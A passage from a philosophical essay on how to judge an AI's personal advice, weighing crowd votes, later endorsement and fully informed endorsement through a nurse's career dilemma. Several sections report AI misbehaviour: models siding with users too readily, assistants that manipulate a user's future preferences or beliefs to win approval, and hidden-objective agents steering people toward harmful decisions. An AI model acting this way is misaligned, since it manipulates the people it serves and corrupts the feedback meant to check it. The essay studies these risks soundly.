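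The arithmetic is simple for three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups do better, but if each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse:

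| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The second column of percentages could easily apply to Maya. Perhaps most unhappy nurses are better off leaving, and forum voters know it. The voters would then be right about most of the nurses who write in. But if Maya differs from most nurses in a way her post doesn't mention, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right about her, and a majority of a thousand voters will almost certainly be wrong. Mill's complaint that society judges individuals by general presumptions still applies when 700 voters share the presumption.

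### Votes that are not independent

Forum voters influence one another. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured this kind of influence with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users had agreed with them, without any of the arguments, and everyone answered again. Those who saw this share changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's opinions. Seeing the share also made many people more confident. A forum voter who reads the comments first sees other people's arguments as well as their verdicts, so a tally of 700 to 300 may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent opinions.

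Secret ballots would not fully solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because the voters share evidence, concepts and ways of thinking. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. It is certainly true of a forum, where everyone reads the same post. If Maya wrote hers after a terrible night shift and left out the colleagues she loves, all 1,000 readers judge without knowing about them.

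Suppose that 80% of posts give a fair picture, and each reader is right about those 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each reader is right about those only 30% of the time. The majority of a huge crowd will be right about nearly all the fair posts and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the average reader's accuracy, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, would give the false result that a huge crowd is almost never wrong. Adding readers can't raise accuracy above 80%, but giving them a better account of the situation could. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic theorem along these lines, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

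### Votes on different questions

Condorcet's theorem also requires everyone to answer the same question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a presidential election, some people may vote for the candidate who would best promote the public good and others for the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "Should I leave nursing?" is at least as ambiguous. One reader considers whether Maya would be happier, another whether she would regret it at 60, and a third what patients would lose. Many will consider what they would do themselves. If 700 people say "leave" but are answering these four different questions, their votes don't add up to a majority on any one of them.

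A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by asking a narrower question, such as whether Maya will be more satisfied with her life in two years if she leaves. The votes are then easier to interpret, but the researcher has chosen a theory of well-being for everyone. Readers who think satisfaction matters less than achievement can no longer express that view.

The correct answer must also be independent of the vote. It can still depend on Maya's own attitudes, as long as she has them before anyone votes. But if she reads that 700 strangers think nursing is beneath her and starts to want something else, a subjectivist may have to say that the vote helped make leaving good for her. Researchers who want evidence about what was already good for her would have to keep the result from her until they had finished.

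### Working out who in the crowd knows most

A simple vote gives everyone equal weight, regardless of how much they know. Anthropologists studying an unfamiliar culture face a similar problem, because they don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants to trust. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a method, now called cultural consensus theory, that estimates both the answers and each informant's reliability from the pattern of agreement among informants.

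The idea is that tennis players will agree with each other about the rules of tennis more than people who have never played, because the players all know the same rules and the others are guessing. The model makes three assumptions. All the informants share one set of correct answers, they answer independently of each other, and each has a fixed probability, D, of knowing the answer to any question. Someone who doesn't know guesses at random. If there are L possible answers to each question, the chance that two people give the same one is:

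chance of a match = D₁ × D₂ + (1 − D₁ × D₂) / L

For yes-or-no questions, this is the same rule that recovered the accuracy of the AI, the person and the standard without an answer key. With at least three informants, it estimates how much each one knows.

The method then uses those estimates to weight people's answers. Suppose one informant knows 80% of the answers and says "true", while another knows 20% and says "false". Allowing for lucky guesses, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 60%. If "true" and "false" were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "true" is correct is 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%.

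Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Without the answer key, it estimated how much each student knew, and its estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. It also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. With only four students, two of them weak, it recovered 37. Its one error with the full group was on a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most students thought this was true, so the method classed it as true, and Romney and colleagues concede that nobody can completely guard against such errors.

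Researchers can also use the method to check whether people share one set of answers. If they do, a single factor, how much each person knows, should explain most of the pattern of agreement. If the people advising Maya were split between a camp that prized ambition and one that prized security, a second factor would probably appear, and the researcher would know that the crowd had no single answer to recover. A plain tally of 700 to 300 can't distinguish two camps from one crowd in which 30% of people made a mistake.

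The method has a more basic limit for questions about one person's good. Romney and colleagues say that it applies to a shared system of beliefs, "not idiosyncratic preferences". *What makes partnerships work?*, a paper that applies the method to partnerships between organisations, reports that researchers have also used it to study what people in Brazil think a good life is. Someone who scored highly in such a study would know what Brazilians generally believe about a good life. An AI could know this better than most Brazilians do, but that wouldn't settle whether such a life would suit a particular person.

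### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that can overrule the majority. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect most others to say yes too. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to make the mistake. Both groups therefore predict many yes answers, and "no" gets more votes than predicted. Across questions including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, choosing the answer that got more votes than predicted led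 to about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

Now suppose that 100 former nurses read Maya's file and say whether she would be more satisfied in two years if she left:

| | Number of nurses | Average prediction of how many will say "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "leave" | 70 | 85% |
| Say "stay" | 30 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 82% |

On average, people predicted that (70 × 85 + 30 × 75) / 100 = 82% would say "leave". Only 70% did, so that answer was less popular than expected. "Stay" got 30% when people expected 18%, so the rule selects it. This could well be right, because the 30 might be nurses who left, were disappointed and know that most people underestimate how much they will miss the ward.

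But the same numbers could arise without anyone knowing more than anyone else. The 30 might care more about security than most people do, and know that they are unusual. They would then say "stay" and predict that most others would say "leave", as the disappointed nurses did. The rule works when people disagree because some have information that others lack. It can't be used to distinguish that kind of disagreement from a difference in values, and advice about how to live usually involves both.

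### When the best answer loses marks

Psychologists have long argued about using a crowd's answers to score tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question shows a face and asks which emotion it expresses. *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* notes that such tests often have no independently correct answer, so researchers use the consensus. The developers of the Eyes Test, in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes, chose the target words and counted one as correct if at least five of eight judges picked it.

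Other tests give partial marks according to how many people chose each answer. Suppose 60% of a reference group say a man in a photograph is angry, 30% say he is afraid and 10% say he is contemptuous. A test-taker who answers "angry" gets 0.6 of a mark, and one who answers "contemptuous" gets 0.1. If the man was hiding his contempt, the most perceptive test-takers get the lowest mark. Test-takers get the highest possible score by giving the most common answer every time.

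Critics such as Gerald Matthews, Moshe Zeidner and Richard Roberts objected that a test scored this way cannot contain truly difficult questions. On an ordinary intelligence test, the hardest questions separate the best from the merely good because only a few people get them right. Under consensus scoring, when only a few people find the right answer, they lose marks because most people answered differently.

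John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso, who developed the best-known test of this kind, had two main replies to the critics. One was that people got very similar results whether they were scored against the general public's consensus or that of 21 researchers who study emotion. This is some evidence that the public's answers are not arbitrary, and it fits the theory that ordinary people's judgments are like experts' but with more random error. But it does not answer the critics, because someone more perceptive than the researchers would lose marks under both methods.

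Their other reply is that emotional expressions get some of their meaning from shared understanding. This seems right, and it helps show where a crowd has authority. If nearly everyone in a community finds a remark rude, it is hard to deny that it was rude there, since rudeness is largely a matter of what people take as an insult. Some disputes on r/AmITheAsshole are like this, so the forum's voters are well placed to settle them. But whether Maya should retrain is not a matter of convention in this way, and on any of the main theories of well-being, 700 strangers could be wrong about it.

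Giving more weight to people who seem to know more does not remove the problem. Cultural consensus theory measures people's knowledge by how well they agree with others, so it would treat the most perceptive judge of faces as one of the least competent. The surprisingly popular rule can select a minority's correct answer, but only if more people give that answer than respondents predicted. An AI that noticed something in Maya's messages that everyone else had missed would be a minority of one, which may be too small for the rule to work.

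### What crowds can correct

The natural reply is that crowds correct individual biases. Maya is tired, annoyed with her manager and perhaps flattered by the idea of a new profession, while strangers on a forum are not. People in a quarrel are especially bad at judging their own conduct, which is why they ask outsiders. If readers have different prejudices, many of those prejudices will cancel out in a large group. An AI trained to please its user may share the user's bias, so a crowd is a sensible check on the AI.

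The reply is strongest when the crowd goes against the person who told the story. Posters choose which facts to include and usually present themselves fairly well, so a verdict against the poster is more credible than one that clears them. The 11 models sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 posts, and the crowd had found the poster at fault in every one. The finding that the models sided with users too readily is therefore fairly secure, even though the forum is sometimes wrong.

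Averaging does not remove a bias that most of the crowd shares. If most forum users are young and have few dependants, they may underrate a steady income however many of them vote. And agreement with a crowd, like agreement with experts, cannot show that an AI's judgments are better than theirs. The reply supports using crowds only to catch mistakes that people make because they are too close to their own situation.

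A large group of former nurses could replace the counsellors in the blind comparison of plans like Maya's with the AI's advice. If they voted separately and usually preferred the AI's advice when it conflicted with the plan, that would be fair evidence that the AI had caught errors that experienced outsiders also recognise. But like the counsellors, they could reward only advice they recognised as good.

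## The person's later endorsement

Later endorsement is a person's actual judgment, after living with a decision, that it was right. To use it as a standard, a researcher records what the AI advised, waits, and asks the person. After a year, Maya will know things about her decision that no counsellor or forum voter could have known, such as whether the new rota let her sleep and how often she still thinks about the course.

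This standard can go against what someone thinks now and still let them decide what was right. If Maya wants to leave today, the advice to stay is wrong by the standard of her present approval. If she later decides that staying was right, she has overruled her own earlier view. An AI could therefore score higher than she does, which is impossible when her present choice defines the right answer. The standard also fits both views of her authority. If her attitudes determine what is good for her, her verdict on a year she has lived through seems a better guide than a wish she had after a night shift. If she is merely the best-informed judge of what is good for her, she will be better informed after living through that year.

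Endorsing a decision is different from being pleased with its result. In *Transforming Others*, a philosophical paper on deciding for other people, Howard (2015) imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the decision was indefensible. Conversely, Maya might have a miserable year on the ward and still think that staying was right, given her savings. A researcher may therefore get different answers to "Are you glad?" and "Was it the right decision?"

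### From "thank you" to "as judged by themselves"

In 1975, Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, proposed a "thank you" theory of when a state may treat mentally ill people against their will. It held that patients too ill to see that they need treatment will be grateful for it once they recover. Stone's criteria included a serious illness that doctors can diagnose reliably and a refusal that the patient is not competent to make. He also asked whether a reasonable person with the same illness would give up some freedom in exchange for the likely results of treatment in that particular hospital. *Oregon's Civil Commitment Statute* (Bloom, Shore and Treleaven, 1979) reports a judicial survey on the theory.

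Under the "thank you" theory, a court has to decide before the patient recovers, so it predicts whether a reasonable person in the patient's place would later be grateful. Howard explains that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly saw parents' power over their children as a wager that the children will one day recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent".

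Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied a related idea to ordinary adult decisions in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected that the phrase doesn't specify when people judge or in what state of mind. In practice, he argued, Thaler and Sunstein appealed to what people would choose if they had full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. Sugden doubted that people have such preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. A person who planned to eat fruit and then chose cake may have changed their mind without making any error.

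Sunstein replied that the phrase often gives a clear answer, as when people want help with a lack of self-control. But he conceded that it may not identify a single best option if people would be content with whichever one the nudge produced, or if the nudge shaped their preferences. Later endorsement avoids Sugden's complaint because the researcher asks a real person instead of imagining an ideal one, but it still has the problem that Sunstein conceded.

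### What patients say after involuntary treatment

Psychiatric researchers have measured how often patients admitted to hospital against their will later endorse the decision. Between 2003 and 2005, they recruited 2,326 such patients in 11 European countries and interviewed them within a week of admission, then again after one month and three months. At each follow-up, patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The researchers counted any rating above 5 as "right".

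| Site | "Right" after one month | "Right" after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% | 86% |
| Germany | 64% | 70% |
| England | 47% | 54% |
| Lithuania | 39% | 51% |
| Sweden | 58% | 46% |
| All 11 countries | 55% | 63% |

A majority therefore endorsed a decision that others had made against their will, which is some support for Stone. But more than a third did not, even after three months, when the acute phase of the illness should have passed for most of them. This group includes the roughly one in nine patients who chose the exact midpoint.

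The range between countries, from 46% to 86% after three months, is harder to explain. It persisted when the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients, including their diagnoses. Some samples were small, with only 54 answers from Sweden and 45 from Lithuania, and a few hospitals cannot represent a whole country. Still, several of the larger differences were too big to be due to chance. Legal protection also varied, with Germany meeting all seven of the researchers' criteria and England meeting one. Patients tended to be more positive where protection was stronger, but the researchers describe any such explanation as speculative.

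In a linked study of 22 English hospitals, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to say a year later that their admission had been justified. Diagnosis and the severity of symptoms did not predict their answers. This suggests that patients may have been partly judging how they were treated. Two people who needed to be in hospital equally may judge their admissions differently because one had kind nurses and the other had rude ones. Similarly, Maya's verdict on staying could depend heavily on whether her ward happened to get a better manager that year.

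The European study also lost many participants. Of 4,651 eligible patients, only 2,326 had a first interview. The rest refused, were too unwell, or had left the hospital. After three months, 1,497 patients answered the question, and 63% of them said "right". The figure for all 2,326 would be about 41% if everyone who did not answer would have said "wrong", and about 76% if they would all have said "right". Neither extreme is likely, but patients who are angry about their admission may well be less willing to talk to researchers.

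Even with perfect follow-up, there would have been no comparison with similar patients who had stayed at home. Nobody asked them whether staying there had been right, and perhaps 63% of them would also have said yes.

### Approval after acting on an AI's advice

The nearest evidence about AI comes from people's ratings of their own conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for three kinds of risk. A conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's (for instance, by declaring a partner "toxic" and telling the user to leave), or lead the user to act against their own values (for instance, by sending a personal message the AI had written word for word). Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted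 beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rates were much higher when people discussed matters such as relationships.

To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got an above-average share of thumbs up. But approval was well below average when there were signs that the harm had actually happened, with users adopting the AI's value judgments or acting on its scripts. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

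Part of the drop comes from the method, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that later judgment corrects present approval. The signs that someone had acted on a script often included regret, so the classifier tended to pick out people who were already unhappy. Users who sent a script and were pleased with the reply had less reason to come back and mention it. The ratings also came from people who chose to give them and covered whole conversations, so they are very different from a considered verdict after a year.

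Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving above-average approval. Some had acted on those beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still held them. This is a more serious problem for later endorsement, which can correct a mistake only if the person discovers it. Someone who wrongly concludes that a friend has betrayed them and cuts off contact may never learn they were wrong, and could endorse the AI's advice for the rest of their life.

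### Being glad either way

A person can also endorse a worse option without believing anything false. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) begins with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. Harman expects to be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and concludes that she should work, which seems sensible. But a 14-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. She can predict now that if she has the child, she will love him and be glad that he exists, yet this still seems a bad reason to have a baby at 14.

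Harman denies that the problem is love clouding the mother's judgment, because it is reasonable for a mother to prefer a world that contains her child. She can know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish that she had. Harman locates the mistake in the 14-year-old's reasoning in a tempting principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which holds that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer changes when the people one loves change, and the mother's preference depends on a love that the 14-year-old does not yet have.

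If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman argues that waiting would be so much better for the girl that having the baby now would be unreasonable, even if she would be glad of it afterwards.

Something similar could easily happen to Maya. Suppose she stays in nursing and, six months later, falls in love with a new colleague. She may sincerely say that staying was the best decision she ever made. Her endorsement would be informed and reasonable, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether nursing suits her.

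Harman does not think people should ignore their future attitudes. Expecting to be glad is usually a good sign, and it works for the paper because a night's work won't change whom she loves or who she is. Later endorsement should therefore be most reliable for small decisions and least reliable for decisions such as whether to have children or move abroad, where good advice would matter most.

People can also come to endorse their situation because they have given up on anything better. The social theorist Jon Elster, who wrote about such adaptive preferences, compared these people to the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen made the same point about people in lasting poverty. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI shapes what people want, cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes people's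 preferences about work, care and speaking up for themselves. If Maya's colleagues have spent a year telling her that nurses like her never succeed elsewhere, her contentment is weak evidence that the advice to stay was good.

But adapting is not always a mistake. Someone who can no longer run after an injury may discover a passion for chess and truly enjoy it. A researcher who discounts Maya's contentment as adaptation but accepts the chess player's needs a reason, apart from what Maya says, to think her circumstances were bad for her. An objective list theory can supply one, but a researcher who relies on it is no longer leaving the verdict to Maya.

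Memory can also bias a person's later endorsement. In experiments that Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson published in 2000, people looking back on a choice tended to attribute more of the good features to the option they had picked and more of the bad ones to the option they had rejected. Kanwal and Tran summarise related research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they often are when people ask an AI what to do.

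Although this bias favours whatever a person did, it may not cancel out completely when a researcher compares people who followed the AI with people who followed their own plans. People may defend a choice more loyally when it was their own idea, and blame the AI when its idea fails. Sharma and colleagues, for example, recorded the comment "you made me do stupid things".

### When the decision changes the judge

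The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, such as what it is like to be a parent, and they change what people care about most. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say they love it and would never go back. But becoming vampires changed their tastes, so it is unclear why a human should defer to them.

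A career can also change what a person values, if less dramatically. Suppose ten more years on the ward would make Maya value loyalty and calm, while a new profession would make her value ambition. Each future Maya would endorse the path that produced her. The two would not disagree about the facts, and neither could judge neutrally which of them Maya should become.

John Rawls denied that later acceptance justifies overriding someone. In his example, a psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another, and she comes to approve of both the new belief and the treatment. The treatment itself caused her approval. Howard thinks this objection doesn't settle the question, because everyone's values have causes, including their upbringing, and an adult who resented piano lessons as a child may now have excellent reasons for being glad of them.

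Howard tells a story about the Fratellini family of clowns. An elderly clown explained on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The son endorsed the decision completely, but it was still monstrous. Howard thinks the father's mistake would be to consider only the future in which he breaks the boy's legs. Future attitudes can help justify a decision only if one considers the attitudes each alternative would produce. A son with healthy legs would presumably have been very glad that his father left them alone.

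In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person combine the different judges by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Maya now rates staying at 4 out of 10 and leaving at 8. Her future self will rate staying at 9 if she stays, and leaving at 7 if she leaves. With equal weight on the present and the future, staying scores (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5 and leaving scores (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5. If the future self has three quarters of the weight, staying scores 7.75 and leaving 7.25, so the ranking reverses.

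Scoring by later endorsement gives all the weight to the future self and none to the present self. It is hard to see why that should be the right weighting for everyone. Pettigrew's method at least makes the choice of weights explicit, although it also assumes that a score of 7 from one self means the same as a 7 from another.

### Endorsement that the AI has produced

An AI that talks to Maya every day can raise its score by swaying her later verdict, and it may even influence who she becomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) sets out this problem mathematically. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice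 ends up eating badly but feeling satisfied, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

In another example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, and his original self would score each exposure at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a believer and scores each exposure at +100. If Bob's score at each step counts, the AI loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so its total is positive from the third step on. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the total is positive from the first step, because the converted Bob also approves of the exposure that converted him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that scoring an AI by the person's final judgment gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. They compare this with the standard method of training language models on human ratings, in which people rate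 an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

They also propose a much stricter rule. An AI may influence someone only if every version of the person that could result, including the original one, would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. The original Bob would veto his own conversion. But the rule can be so strict that the AI isn't allowed to do anything. It would also let the present Maya, who wants to leave, veto any attempt to talk her into staying. This would remove the main attraction of later endorsement, which is that it can go against her present view.

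Later work suggests the worry is realistic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of how to expose manipulation by AI, reports that Sabour and colleagues found AI agents with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shapes a user's wishes to suit its own ends while appearing to serve them. The system doesn't need to intend any of this, because if developers train it to get good verdicts, whatever behaviour produces them will tend to survive.

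The best reply is that people influence each other's judgments all the time, often for the better. A good therapist changes what patients want, and nobody thinks this makes their gratitude worthless. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will inevitably shape people's preferences. They would judge the influence partly by whether people endorse the result on reflection, and partly by whether the influence is well grounded in evidence and free of manipulation. On this view, endorsement counts for more if the person still holds it after learning how it came about.

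Researchers can test for that by showing people what happened and asking again. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did something similar with reliance on AI. Fifty-two American adults who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions uploaded their chat histories, 140,834 messages in total. An automated tool separated requests for a verdict, such as "Am I being unreasonable?", from requests for help thinking something through. Only 12 participants had correctly identified their most common kind of request beforehand, and 35 expressed surprise at the results.

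After seeing their own data, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less than they would like. Nineteen planned to ask it for verdicts less often. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" These responses don't show general regret, and without a comparison group that never saw its data, it is unclear how many participants changed their minds because of the tool. Participants were also judging their habit of using AI, and a person can dislike relying on an adviser even when the advice was excellent. But if so many people are mistaken about how they use AI, their endorsement of what it has done for them may also rest on mistaken beliefs.

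### Choosing when to ask

Endorsement also depends on when the person is asked. At 20 hospitals in the linked English study, 45% of patients said their admission was right after one month and 50% did after three. A year after admission, across all 22 hospitals, 40% did. Different patients dropped out at each stage, so some of the change may not come from patients changing their minds. Even so, a researcher who stopped at three months would have reported growing acceptance, while one who asked only at a year would have reported that most patients did not think their admission was right.

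For career decisions, the choice of when to ask the person could determine the result in advance. If Maya leaves and retraining takes four years, after one year she will be poor, tired and surrounded by younger students, but after ten years she may be very glad she left. A study that surveys everyone at 12 months will favour an AI that tells people to stay in their jobs.

Researchers can ask the person on several dates fixed before the study begins and report all the answers, which at least stops them from picking the most flattering one. If the answers conflict, someone has to decide how much weight to give each date. The last answer isn't obviously the most accurate, since by then the person may have forgotten what the alternatives were like.

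### Asking both groups

Most of these problems arise because researchers usually hear only from people who took one of the options. A better test would assign people at random to option A or option B and later ask both groups whether their option was right.

Suppose 80% of the people who got A endorse it, and 75% of the people who got B endorse B. The 80% is weak support for A, because most people would have approved of either option. Since the groups are random samples of the same population, about 80% of everyone would endorse A if they got it, and about 75% would endorse B if they got that. These shares add up to 155%, so at least 55% of people would endorse whichever option they got. Between 5% and 25% would endorse A but not B. A study would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this five-point difference.

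The same design could compare an AI with the people it advises. Researchers would record each person's own plan, keep only the cases where the AI recommended something different, and randomly assign half the people to follow the AI and half to follow their plan. If 85% of the first group and 60% of the second later said that their course was right, at least 25% of people would have endorsed the AI's option but not their own. That would be serious evidence that the AI had predicted better than the people themselves what they would come to endorse.

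Researchers can't order nurses to stay or leave, but they can randomise the advice people hear, or recruit people willing to let a coin decide, as in the coin-toss experiment. Some people will ignore randomised advice, which shrinks the measured gap. If the AI's advice changes what only 40% of people do, a true gap of 25 points would show up as about 10, provided those people are typical of the rest.

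The AI also has to avoid influencing people between the decision and the interview, or treat both groups alike, so that its influence alone cannot produce the 85%. A third group that never talks to the AI would show how people's views change without it.

Random assignment removes the advantage an option gets merely because people come to like what they have, but it doesn't give the two groups the same values. If A makes people easily contented and B makes them self-critical, more people will endorse A, even if B gives them better lives by some other measure. Asking how strongly people endorse their option would add useful detail, but contented people may also give higher ratings. In a case like Harman's, the test would probably end in a tie, because nearly all of the young mothers and nearly all of the women who waited would be glad of what they did. Researchers would be right to treat the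 tie as a reason not to rely on the mothers' gladness, but they would need another standard to conclude that waiting was better.

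## What the person would endorse if fully informed

Harman's young mother and the woman who waited are both glad of what they did, but each has lived only one of the two lives. To decide between their judgments, a philosopher can use the standard of informed endorsement, which is what someone would choose if she knew how both lives would go and reasoned about them without mistakes. Nobody ever makes that judgment, so researchers can't record it as they can record each woman's view of her own choice.

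Philosophers accept that drawback because a person's real judgments, even late ones, can be wrong without the person noticing. Maya might be glad she stayed in nursing only because she never found out that the course offered nurses a bursary. Or she might be glad because she has given up hoping for anything better, or because an AI spent the year telling her how wise she was. A fully informed Maya would know about the bursary and why she was content. By this standard, the real Maya could be wrong about her good at 34 and still wrong at 74. An AI that could work out what the informed Maya would say might therefore judge her good more accurately than she ever does.

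### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes the classic definition, which comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Something is desirable to the degree that a person would desire it if they thought they could get it by their own action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of the state of attainment". So Maya would need to know the facts about the ward and also feel in advance what it is like at 3 a.m. in ten years' time. Sidgwick went beyond this definition and eventually concluded that pleasure is the only ultimate good.

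In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the right moments, without anyone praising, blaming or rewarding them. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Suppose Maya wants to retrain because she thinks her parents respect only graduates. If the wish would fade once she had reminded herself often enough that they are proud of her, it is irrational in Brandt's sense.

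Brandt counted only information supported by the science and public evidence of the person's own time. According to Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism*, the philosopher Don Loeb objected that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. Smoking, for example, was already bad for people before scientists discovered that it causes cancer.

Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986), adds a step. He imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of her own body, mind, history and circumstances. For Railton, what is good for A is roughly what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were about to find herself in A's actual condition.

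His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The extra step matters because A+ has different needs from A. A+ already has all the information, but she may well want A to learn more. Similarly, an informed Maya with flawless reasoning might cope easily with a demanding course, but she might advise the real Maya against taking it, knowing that the real Maya has already dropped two courses.

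Railton thinks water is good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give the advice. People can learn such facts by trial and error. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up, feels better, and gradually acquires a taste for clear drinks when he is ill abroad. Railton therefore predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than third parties do, although he thinks people fairly often live normal lives without recognising some of their most basic interests.

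This suggests that an AI is most likely to know better than the person about choices the person has little experience with. Maya has had hundreds of chances to learn which shifts exhaust her, but none to learn what changing profession is like.

### Whether one person can compare two lives

An informed Maya has to appreciate both lives from the inside, and *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this is unworkable. One difficulty is that experiences change the person who has them. Nobody can learn what each of their possible first kisses would have been like by trying them all, because only one would be a first kiss. If the informed Maya goes through the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has verdicts from selves with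 different tastes and no obvious way to combine them.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

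Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that the objection does not apply to a more modest standard, in which the person knows everything she is capable of knowing. Other defenders accept rough comparisons. People compare one holiday with another, or one ice cream with another, without perfect knowledge of either, and the philosopher Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being precise.

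These replies seem good enough for many practical decisions. Nursing and accountancy differ less than empathy and obtuseness do, and Maya can learn a lot about an accountant's day without becoming an accountant. But the modest standard has less authority, because an informed Maya who knows only what Maya could learn can still be wrong about the rest.

### Two orders, two verdicts

The order in which Maya learns the facts could also change her verdict. Suppose she starts out undecided. Former patients can tell her what her care meant to them, and nurses in their fifties can tell her what another 20 years of night shifts did to their health.

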